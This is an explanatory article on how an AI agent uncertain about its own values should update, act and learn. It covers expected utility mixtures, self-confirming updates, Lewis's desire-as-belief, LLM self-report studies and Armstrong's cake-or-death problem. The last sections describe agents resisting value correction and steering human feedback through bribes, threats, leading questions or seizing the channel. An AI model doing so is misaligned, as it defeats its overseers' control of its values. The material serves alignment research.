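# Modelling an AI's uncertainty about its own preferences: updating that cannot be manipulated, preservation of value, and convergence

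## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own preferences?

An agent is uncertain about its own preferences when it can choose between actions but does not know for sure which outcomes it values, or which it is meant to value. Textbook decision theory leaves this case out, because it assumes that a decision maker may be uncertain about facts such as tomorrow's weather but always knows what she wants. Research on AI safety has revived the case because writing values directly into an artificial agent is very hard and mistakes could have severe consequences, as Armstrong noted in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Several researchers have therefore proposed agents that learn their values as they develop. Such an agent needs a rule for learning what it values and a rule for acting before it has finished learning. Simple versions of both rules are easy to write down, but they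 make the agent behave badly.

### Utility functions and their average

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, a doctoral thesis in mathematics, describes the usual way to find these numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, that would make the agent indifferent between that gamble and the outcome itself. For example, if someone is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of the best fruit in the shop (and otherwise the worst), the apple has utility 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because doubling every number or adding ten to each would not change any of the agent's choices.

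Most actions have uncertain results, so the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 70% chance of an outcome worth 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. Under expected utility theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) repeats one argument for the theory, which is that agents with circular preferences will pay to trade their way round the circle and end up poorer. The theory has rivals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods and risk-aversion among the challenges to it, but it remains the prevailing account and the starting point for nearly all work on uncertain preferences.

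Now let the agent be unsure which utility function is its own. Each candidate is a value hypothesis, and the probability that the agent gives to it is a credence. Take an agent that gives 60% to "I value paperclips" and 40% to "I value human flourishing". (Paperclips are the field's stock example of a goal that is harmless in moderation and ruinous without limit.) The obvious way for it to decide is to average the two utility functions, weighting each by its credence. The result is the mixture:

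$$M(x) = 0.6\,u_P(x) + 0.4\,u_H(x)$$

Suppose the agent can build either a factory, worth 1 on the paperclip hypothesis and 0 on the flourishing hypothesis, or a hospital, worth 0 on the paperclip hypothesis and 1 on the flourishing hypothesis. The factory scores 0.6 on the mixture and the hospital scores 0.4, so the agent builds the factory.

Boutilier (2003) calls this quantity "expected expected utility" because it averages over outcomes and then over utility functions. He also points out a serious weakness, which is that the resulting decisions depend on the scale chosen for each utility function. In the factory and hospital example, if we double every number in the flourishing function, an agent certain that it valued flourishing would choose just as before, since the unit was arbitrary. But the hospital now scores 0.8 on the mixture against the factory's 0.6, so the uncertain agent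 builds the hospital instead of the factory.

Averaging therefore needs a common scale. Boutilier, as Houlding reports, assumes that all the candidate utility functions share the same best and worst outcomes. That may be tolerable for people choosing between cars, but it is plainly false of the 60/40 agent, for which a universe of paperclips is the best outcome on one hypothesis and close to the worst on the other. Houlding drops the assumption and instead asks for a judgement that compares outcomes across hypotheses. Suppose the factory has utility 1 under the paperclip hypothesis and the hospital has utility 0.5 under the flourishing hypothesis. The agent should then be indifferent between the hospital, with flourishing as its true value, and a gamble with equal chances of the factory, with paperclips as its true value, and an outcome with utility 0. The gamble is hypothetical, because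 nobody can make an agent's true values depend on a coin toss, but it shows what the agent would have to know for the average to mean anything.

### Bayes' rule and a limit on what one can expect to learn

Credences should move with evidence. Suppose the 60/40 agent is about to open the design notes that its engineers left behind. If it values flourishing, there is a 70% chance that the notes mention human welfare; if it values paperclips, the chance is 20%. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

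$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The overall chance of a mention is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the agent finds one, its credence in flourishing rises from 40% to 0.28 / 0.4 = 70%. If it finds none, the credence falls to 0.12 / 0.6 = 20%.

The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which is the credence the agent started with. This follows from a rule that Yudkowsky (2007) named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The credence an agent expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the credence it holds now. Statisticians know this as the law of total expectation. To show how people break the rule, Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about the trials in 1631. The trials treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds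 that witches dissemble. Under the rule, if fear in prison is evidence of guilt, calm must be at least some evidence of innocence.

An agent studying its own values can look for evidence that tests a hypothesis, but conservation of expected evidence implies that no plan can legitimately make it expect to become more confident of a fixed proposition than it is today. If the agent can foresee that an action will, on average, raise its credence in some convenient hypothesis, then either its way of learning is faulty or the thing it is learning about is not fixed.

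### Adaptive utility and Dewey's value learner

Economists had a version of this agent long before AI researchers did. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced it as "adaptive utility" in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 1979. They objected, there and in a later book chapter, *Adaptive Utility* (1987), that decision theory lets people revise their probabilities in light of new information but makes no provision for revising their utilities. In Houlding's formulation, an unknown "state of mind" θ represents the decision maker's true preferences, and adaptive utility is the expectation of u(r | θ) over her beliefs about θ, which is the same mixture as before.

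Houlding's example is a person buying lunch who has eaten many apples and never a banana. To add numbers, suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. For a single lunch she should choose the apple, because the banana is worth only 0.5 on average. Her uncertainty makes no difference here, and she can treat her average guess as her actual preference. Over two lunches, however, she should try the banana first. Two apples are worth 1.2. A banana today is worth 0.5 on average, and tomorrow she either has another banana, worth 1, or goes back to apples at 0.6, which averages 0.8, for a total of 1.3. Cyert and DeGroot, in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), describe this sort of trial as an investment whose return is information.

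Some evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which buyers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever looks best now. However, choosing the wrong detergent does little harm.

The AI version came with Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's starting point, according to LessWrong's *value learning* entry, was dissatisfaction with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward: the reward can come apart from whatever its designers cared about. He proposed to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, with a probability for each that depends on the history of the agent's actions and observations. In simplified notation,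 the agent picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_0, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h₀ is the history so far, and h is any complete history that might follow. For each h, the agent works out how likely h is if it takes action a. It then scores h by every utility function in the pool, weighting each score by the credence that function would have at the end of h.

According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the weights used to score a possible future are the credences that would hold if that future came to pass, not today's credences. An agent's actions therefore affect both what happens and the standard the agent will use to judge it. With a well-behaved P(U | h) this is harmless, and even useful, since it makes the agent value information much as the banana buyer does. The formula alone cannot guarantee good behaviour, because it does not specify P(U | h). In *Desiderata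 for a model of human values*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2015) similarly argued that Dewey's definition is a reasonable start but gives neither people nor the AI any criteria for judging whether a candidate utility function is correct.

### Whose preferences, and do they exist yet?

"Its own preferences" can mean at least three different things, and the literature slides between them.

On one reading, called adaptive utility, the agent already has a utility function but does not know which one it is. Houlding insists that the decision maker cannot choose her true preferences, θ, and can no more decide that she truly likes bananas than she can decide tomorrow's weather. Her preferences are fixed, and she only updates her beliefs about them. An AI could well be in this position. *Math for AI safety* treats it as an assumption that an agent trained to maximise a reward function adopts that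 function as its own goal, and says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, the agent may know no more about what it values than its makers do.

Alternatively, the preferences belong to someone else, and the agent's job is to satisfy them. Boutilier's agents decide on behalf of a user whose utility function they must assess. There is again a fact to discover, but the evidence must come from another person and may never be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a case where one agent learns another's hidden utility from its choices, and recovers a function that differs from the original but generates the same preferences. Suppose a person prefers apples to pears and pears to plums. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit that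 ranking, and so do 1, 0.9 and 0. If the choice is between a guaranteed pear and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a plum, the first set favours the gamble and the second favours the pear.

Alternatively, an agent's values may still be forming. Armstrong compares agents that learn values during their development to human children, and we don't suppose that a four-year-old already has a complete but hidden adult utility function. London and Mohseni (2025) formalise the idea in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* and contrast it with the approach of Cyert and DeGroot, who treated the problem as estimating an unknown parameter. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each sees only two options, "divide it" or "fight over it". On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker realises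 that he wants the rind, so "divide it" splits into options that neither had distinguished before.

On this last reading there may be no fixed proposition for a credence to be about, so conservation of expected evidence does not straightforwardly apply. London and Mohseni instead use a similar condition, that the value an agent gives an option now must equal the value it expects to give that option after reflection. The arborist might rate "divide it" at 0.5 because she thinks it equally likely to mean a division worth 0.9 to her or one worth 0.1. Reflection helps her, even though it does not raise that average, because once she can tell the two divisions apart she can ask for the better one.

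### Five criteria for a better model

In March 2023 a contributor to an online forum asked whether anyone knew of a good model of uncertain preferences. The contributor started from the interpretation in which values are still forming, and wondered how a new and incoherent superintelligence might reflect on its values and settle on something consistent. The contributor proposed treating the agent as if it had a fixed utility function but was unsure which one. The 60/40 agent comes from the same post, as do five criteria that a model should meet.

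1. The agent's own predictable behaviour should cause no odd updates. An agent that builds the factory because paperclips are the leading hypothesis, and then takes the factory as proof that it values paperclips, has gone from 60% to certainty without learning anything.
2. A designated class of events, something like human feedback, should count as evidence about values, and nothing else should. People can then control what the agent learns.
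3. The model should preserve value. If the 60/40 agent expects no further information about its preferences, it should not bet everything on paperclips. It should save at least some part of the universe for human flourishing.
4. Credences should converge. In the best case, the process ends in strong conclusions about what the agent values.
5. The pool should contain a "none of the above" hypothesis. An agent that suspects none of its candidates fits the evidence should favour shutting down and sending its operators an error log.

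The fifth criterion guards against the agent becoming more confident in a hypothesis that predicted the evidence badly, just because the alternatives did even worse. Suppose the agent sees evidence that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring under the paperclip hypothesis and a 1 in 10,000 chance under the flourishing hypothesis. Both hypotheses predicted the evidence badly, so a sensible observer would wonder whether the agent values something else altogether. But under Bayes' rule, credences over a closed pool must add up to 100%, so the agent's credence in paperclips rises to about 94%.

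Dewey's formula does not guarantee that an agent meets any of the five criteria. Whether the agent meets those about evidence, convergence and the missing hypothesis depends entirely on the pool and on P(U | h), which the formula leaves to the designer. Preservation of value concerns how the agent acts on its credences, not how it forms them, and simple averaging can fail this criterion even when every credence is right. The forum contributor thought that using Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between parties, between the hypotheses came close to the desired properties, but was not sure.

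Sotala's 2015 list of desiderata is for a model of human values, starting with those of a single person, so it does not compete with these criteria. The model should be useful for AI safety engineering, psychologically realistic, testable, explicit about what values do in the mind, and integrated with related sciences such as moral psychology. It should also account for inner conflict (the addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it), values that change over time, and the extension of old values to new situations. Sotala's example of such an extension is American property law, which gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land until the arrival of aeroplanes led the law to restrict them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses the same problem, and proposes that machines infer some of a person's values from that person's other values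 as well as from behaviour.

A proposal can do well on one list and badly on the other. Sotala applied his own criteria to a design by Sezener, which equates a person's values with a single reward function and searches for the program that generates it. He found that an agent like Dewey's could use the design's probabilities directly, but that the design had no clear place for inner conflict, changing values or new values. Conversely, an agent could have a faultless psychological account of human values in its pool and still take its own factory as proof that it wants paperclips.

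## Should an agent treat its own actions as evidence of what it wants?

People sometimes learn what they want by noticing what they do. Someone who keeps putting off a job application may conclude that she doesn't want the job, and she may well be right. An agent that is unsure of its values could reason the same way about itself. Whether this works depends on what caused the action, and in the simplest case it fails completely.

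### The self-confirming update

Take the 60/40 agent again, just after it has built the factory. It considers what this shows. A paperclip maximiser would certainly have built the factory and a flourishing maximiser certainly wouldn't have, so Bayes' rule seems to give

$$P(\text{paperclips} \mid \text{factory}) = \frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0} = 1$$

The arithmetic is right but the likelihoods are wrong. The 1 and the 0 describe agents that know their own values and act on them. This agent doesn't know its values. It acts on the mixture, and the mixture favours the factory whichever hypothesis is true. The chance of seeing the factory go up is therefore 1 on both hypotheses:

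$$P(\text{paperclips} \mid \text{factory}) = \frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1} = 0.6$$

Evidence changes a credence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Here it is equally likely under both, so the credence should not change. The agent could also have spotted the mistake in advance, because it could foresee both the factory and its own later certainty, and conservation of expected evidence rules out a change in credence that the agent can predict.

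The wrong likelihoods distort the agent's choice as well as its beliefs. Dewey's formula uses the credences the agent would hold after acting. If building the factory would make the agent certain that it values paperclips, and building the hospital would make it certain that it values flourishing, both actions score 1. Every action that some hypothesis recommends gets the same score, so the agent may as well take the easiest. With the right likelihoods, the scores go back to 0.6 and 0.4.

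### The prize-or-frog problem

An agent can end up with the wrong likelihoods by accident when it learns from experts and then has to act without knowing what they knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. From the expert's games, a system learns a probabilistic model of the prize's location (θ), the box the expert opens (a) and what is inside it (o).

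The system does well when it only watches the expert. It can't predict which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the system infers that the prize is there. This inference is sound because the expert knew where the prize was.

Now the system plays the game itself, and nobody tells it where the prize is. Its model still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, it gets P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. It is then sure that it will find the prize, as it would have been if it had picked box 2, but the real chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

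The location of the prize caused the expert's choice of box, but it didn't cause the system's. The remedy is to treat the system's action as an intervention, written do(a), which means that the system sets the action independently of its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Someone who sees that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes learns something about the season, but someone who turns it on for ten minutes doesn't, although she can still learn how slippery the pavement gets. To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes the term that links the action to its causes and leaves every other term unchanged.

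For the two boxes, this gives two different rules for updating after the box is open:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The two rules differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would do a. The second rule omits this term, so picking box 1 leaves the system's probability for each box at 1/2. If it then finds a frog, it becomes certain, correctly, that the prize is in box 2. Under the first rule, the system has already ruled out box 2, so it gives a frog in box 1 probability zero, and finding one makes the calculation divide zero by zero.

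Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". For example, the lunch buyer from the adaptive utility literature learns whether she likes bananas by eating one, not by buying it.

The problem remains even if the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert opens the right box nine times out of ten. A system that treats its own random pick as the expert's will become 90% confident that it picked the right box, instead of 100%, when it should stay at 50%.

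An agent can satisfy conservation of expected evidence and still make this version of the mistake. The system is equally likely to pick either box, and it becomes certain of whichever one it picks. Its average credence in box 1 after choosing is therefore 1/2, the same as before, even though a coin toss has determined what it believes.

Engineers who work on control or reinforcement learning usually avoid the delusion automatically, because they treat actions as values set from outside the probabilistic model. The danger is greater for sequence models, including language models, which predict actions and observations in a single stream and then generate part of that stream themselves. The paper opens with an imaginary fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers although the customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. The brain may have its own safeguard. When it sends a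 command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which helps it distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### How Thompson sampling follows

Treating past actions as interventions also suggests a way to choose the next one. An agent that wants to act as the expert would, but doesn't know θ, can draw its action from the model's overall prediction:

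$$P(a) = \sum_\theta P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

With many hypotheses, this sum may take too long to compute. Thompson sampling is easier and gives each action the same probability as the sum does. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its credences, then does what an expert certain of that hypothesis would do. Ortega and colleagues derive this procedure from the causal structure of the problem, though people often present it as a useful heuristic.

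In later rounds the agent draws from

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \ldots, a_t),\, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

so its observations change the odds and its own past choices don't. In the box game, if the prize stays put, it opens either box with equal probability in the first round. If it finds a frog in box 1, it opens box 2 from then on. Under broad conditions this procedure converges on what the expert would do.

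The 60/40 agent would build the factory with probability 0.6 and the hospital with probability 0.4. Those probabilities are the same whichever hypothesis is true, because they come from the agent's credences, so the factory is again no evidence for paperclips. If the agent forgets this and updates on its choice, the first draw decides everything. It becomes certain of whichever hypothesis it happened to draw, and it never draws the other one again. (Whether random draws are a good way to hedge between values is a separate matter.)

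### Lewis on desire and belief

Philosophers came to a closely related problem through a debate about motivation. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends David Hume's view that desires move people to act and beliefs only tell them how. Lewis's opponent describes a department that has to hire either Neiss, an affable old friend, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also have a desire, of a colder sort, to hire the best candidate.

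He then tries to refute one precise version of the opposing view, which he calls desire as belief. It holds that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes A to be good:

$$V(A) = P(A \text{ is good})$$

The 60/40 agent appears to fit this description. The factory is worth 1 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other, so its score of 0.6 on the mixture is the agent's credence that the factory is good.

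Lewis gave a simpler version of his proof in a sequel of 1996, and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets it out step by step. The desirability of A is the average worth of the possible worlds in which A is true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Learning that A is true should leave this average alone, since the calculation supposed A all along. But if desire matches belief both before and after the agent learns A, then learning A can't change the agent's belief that A is good either:

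$$P(A \text{ is good} \mid A) = P(A \text{ is good})$$

In other words, the fact that A happened must not be evidence that A is good. The 60/40 agent met this condition once it used the right likelihoods, but ordinary learning can make the condition fail.

Suppose the agent's records are patchy. It gives 50% to having built the factory and, independently, 60% to the factory being good. There are four possibilities:

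| | The factory is good | The factory is not good |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent built it** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **The agent did not build it** | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The agent now learns that it built the factory, that the factory is good, or both. This eliminates the bottom right cell and leaves a total probability of 0.8. Its credence that the factory is good rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, but its credence that the factory is good given that it built it is still 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under desire as belief, the factory's desirability is 0.75, but averaging over worlds where the factory exists gives 0.6. Having built the factory is now evidence against its being good, because building it is enough to make what the agent learned true, whether or not the factory is good.

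Lewis's result doesn't rule out the mixture. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person should desire things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. The mixture is such an expectation if the agent averages over complete outcomes and conditions its credences in the value hypotheses on A wherever A is evidence about them. Lewis refutes the shortcut of calculating the desirability of A from the agent's current credence that A is good, which works only while A is no evidence about values.

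### Replies to Lewis

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) give the reply closest to Ortega and colleagues. One of the solutions they offer is to switch to causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would cause and ignores what it would merely indicate. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. Causal decision theory uses the second kind of supposition.

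In the factory example, suppose that building the factory has no effect on whether it is good. After the agent learns "built or good", the causal desirability of the factory is 0.75, which matches the agent's credence that the factory is good. If the agent then learns that it built the factory, both numbers drop to 0.6, so desire and belief still match. The drop violates the premise that learning A never changes how desirable A is, but the causal theory doesn't need that premise.

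Williams doubts that this is enough. On a common formulation of causal decision theory, an agent that is certain how its actions affect the world calculates desirability as Lewis does, so the contradiction returns. A value-uncertain agent seems able to avoid this by including its value hypotheses among the facts that its actions can't change, as θ is in the box game. An agent certain of all those facts would also be certain of its values, which would remove both the uncertainty and the problem. Williams prefers to question whether an agent could ever learn exactly "built or good" and nothing else. That doubt is fair for people but less forceful for an artificial agent, because a designer can send it almost any message.

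Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, propose a different fix. They split each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and consider agents whose probability for a world is the product of the probabilities of the two parts. Such an agent can learn any purely factual proposition, including that it built the factory, without changing its mind about what is good. The message "built or good" causes a problem only because it mixes facts with values.

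The repair is consistent, but if facts and values are independent, an agent that is supposed to learn its values can't learn anything about them from facts. The design notes that moved the 60/40 agent from 40% to 70% on flourishing would leave it at 40%, and so would anything its operators said or did. Bradley and List don't claim that independence always holds. Where facts and values are correlated, they recommend giving up the premise that learning A never changes the desirability of A. Facts and values are correlated for an agent that learns from human feedback. It needs to treat some facts as evidence about its values, but not its own deliberate choices, so full independence is too strong an assumption.

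Others attack this premise directly. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that in the decision theory Lewis was using, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and what an agent already knows is not news to it. As the agent becomes more confident that A is true, the desirability of A must therefore approach that of a trivial truth. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof depends on a false assumption, which Lewis's own principles can disprove. How much the point about news matters here depends on the scale used for desirability. If an agent assigns fixed utilities to complete outcomes, as in the factory example, learning A does leave the average over A-worlds unchanged, and the value of the trivial truth changes instead.

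Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, found a different loophole. Lewis assumes that "A is good" is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. If "good" partly depends on the agent's own state of mind, the proposition can change as the agent's credences do, and the proof fails. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy a way to escape his argument. It would also be a problem for the 60/40 agent, because a credence in "I value human flourishing" is hard to test if the claim's meaning changes with every update.

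### When behaviour is fair evidence

An agent may still be able to learn what it wants from some of its actions. The 60/40 agent learned nothing from the factory because the factory resulted from its present deliberation, which had no access to its true values. Other behaviour may reflect those values better.

Suppose the agent finds logs from before it ever reflected on its values. They show that when it had spare resources and no instructions, it made paperclips. Training had formed this habit, and training may also have formed whatever values the agent has. Say that an agent trained to value paperclips would have such a habit with probability 0.9, and an agent trained to value flourishing with probability 0.2. Then

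$$P(\text{paperclips} \mid \text{habit}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87$$

This is an ordinary inference and not a self-confirming one, since an outsider with the same logs and starting credences would reach the same probability. If the agent treated every past action as an intervention, it would discard this evidence.

The agent often won't know whether a logged action was a habit or a deliberate choice. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that deliberation would have favoured paperclips on either hypothesis. The likelihoods then become 0.95 and 0.6, and the agent's credence rises only to about 70%. The agent must also avoid double counting. If the logs raise its credence to 87% and it builds more factories as a result, it must not treat those factories as further evidence.

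An agent's uncertainty about its values makes sense only if something other than its current decision rule determines which value hypothesis is true. If its real utility function were whichever function drives its behaviour, an agent that reliably maximises the 60/40 mixture would have the mixture as its utility function, and nothing left to be uncertain about. The deciding factor might be a disposition left by training, in which case unreflective habits are good evidence. It might instead be what the designers intended. Habits are weaker evidence of that, because they may result from training that failed to instil what the designers wanted.

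Whether an action is evidence also depends on the direction of causation. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize was, choosing box 1 would show that the prize was in box 1. An agent whose values are still forming may be in a similar position. If building factories causes it to value paperclips, then building one is evidence about its future values, even when the choice is deliberate. The agent would then be learning how its action will change its values rather than discovering what it valued all along.

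### Can language models describe their own dispositions?

Experiments on today's language models partly test whether an AI system knows how training has changed it. They measure how well a model knows its own behaviour, which isn't quite the same as knowing its values, but a system that can't predict its own behaviour is unlikely to describe the values behind it accurately.

The encouraging results come from models with a new and narrow habit. Betley and colleagues had found that models could describe habits they had acquired in training, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses three tests from that work. Bozoukov and colleagues trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to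 get its partner to say a secret word. They then asked the models, for example, whether they prefer risk or safety, or whether the code they write is secure.

Each model had only a very small change, an add-on of the simplest possible form attached to a single layer. With this change, the share of answers that matched the training was 1.00 for risk, 0.85 for insecure code, and 0.66 and 0.56 for the two secret words. Much heavier training gave 1.00, 0.82, 0.72 and 0.68, in the same order.

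The tables don't include scores for the models before training, so it is hard to say how much of this the training added. The nearest thing to a baseline comes from another part of the study, where the researchers replaced training with a single fixed vector added to the model's internal activity. A vector from the right domain worked about as well as training, but a vector from the risk experiment produced matching answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and a vector from the insecure-code experiment produced matching answers about risk about 10% of the time. This suggests the high scores do depend on the specific habit.

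It doesn't show that the models inspect their habits and report what they find. A single vector that pushes a model towards risk in general could make it both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. For the 60/40 agent, the report could still be useful evidence of its disposition, but only as long as a common cause drove both the habit and the report. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for each context and may have no unified knowledge of themselves.

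In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set a harder test, and the models did badly. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and real rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that the predictions were no help. The study covered nine models from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and tested those three with and without extended reasoning.

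| Information available | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured record in other situations | A different model acting as analyst | 0.28 |
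| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (a simple average) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour and found that they matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than that of the others (0.27 against 0.25). Most likely, the models have learned a general description of how AI assistants behave and repeat it when asked about themselves.

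The models behaved nearly alike on the test of academic ability, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so they had little individual behaviour to predict. In some of the tests with tools, however, the figure was as high as 97%, and the models still couldn't predict that variation. Those tests are also harder to forecast, because even the exact questions show only how a long interaction begins. Larger models did no better than smaller ones at reporting on themselves, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

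The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that, where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So an agent's statement that it values human flourishing may be very weak evidence that it does. If it would make that statement 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise a 40% credence that it is true to about 41%.

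Bozoukov and colleagues asked for a one-word description of a single strong habit that the model had just acquired, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how much a model's behaviour would vary between situations. The latter is closer to what an agent unsure of its own values would need to know before trusting itself in an unfamiliar situation. The second study suggests that such an agent should read its own record as an outsider would, since another model made better use of the record than the model that had produced it.

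Training a model on a record of its own behaviour is less promising. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, which got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models' new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before training.

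## When can an agent steer what it learns about its values?

An agent that can't learn what it values by observing itself can still ask someone. But if it chooses when, whom and how to ask, it has some control over the answer, which determines what it will want afterwards. When one set of values is easier to satisfy than another, the agent may have a reason to steer the answer towards the easier set.

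### Cake or death

The standard illustration comes from a blog post, *Cake, or death!*, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. Armstrong worked through the same sums in his 2015 paper. An agent assigns 50% probability to "cake is good" and 50% to "death is good". Under the cake hypothesis, each cake is worth 1 and each death is worth 0. Under the death hypothesis, these values are reversed. The agent can make either one cake or three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which hypothesis is right, without penalty, and it will treat the answer as final.

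The agent should prefer to ask the programmer before acting. If the programmer says "cake", the agent bakes one cake, worth 1. If the programmer says "death", it causes three deaths, worth 3. The answers are equally likely, so asking has an expected value of 2. If the agent doesn't ask, its credences stay at 50/50, and its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected value of 1.5. An agent that scores each possible future using the credences it would hold in that future, as Dewey's value learner does, will therefore ask.

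This reverses if the designer makes a small mistake in the formula and weights every future by the agent's present credences. The cake that the agent would bake after hearing "cake" then counts for only 0.5, and the three deaths that it would cause after hearing "death" count for 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, and the agent prefers not to ask. It resists any change to its values because it judges its future actions by the values it holds today.

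Correcting the slip leaves a subtler problem. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". Its credences are still 50/50, because its learning rule responds only to answers, not to predictions of answers. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1, and if it doesn't, it will cause three deaths, which it still values at 1.5. So the agent doesn't ask and kills three people, even though it knows what the programmer would have said. If it could make three cakes or one death, the same agent would give up some utility to get the answer.

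A capable agent would have many ways to influence the answer. Armstrong mentions approaching people when they are tired, asking leading questions, offering bribes, making threats, and taking over the communication channel so that the agent can answer its own questions. An agent that generalises from simple examples could also ask about whichever example leads to the answer it prefers. For instance, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, though the two cases are formally similar.

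In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can change the population it consults. The world contains 100 people who always answer "cake" and one who always answers "death", and the agent is responsible for incubating 1,000 more, in any proportion it likes. Making it question somebody at random would not stop it from steering the answer, because it could first create 1,000 people who answer "death" and so raise the chance of hearing "death" from about 1% to about 91%.

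### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy is to apply conservation of expected evidence to values. Write C(u) for the claim that utility function u is the correct one. Then for every candidate u and every action a, the agent must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

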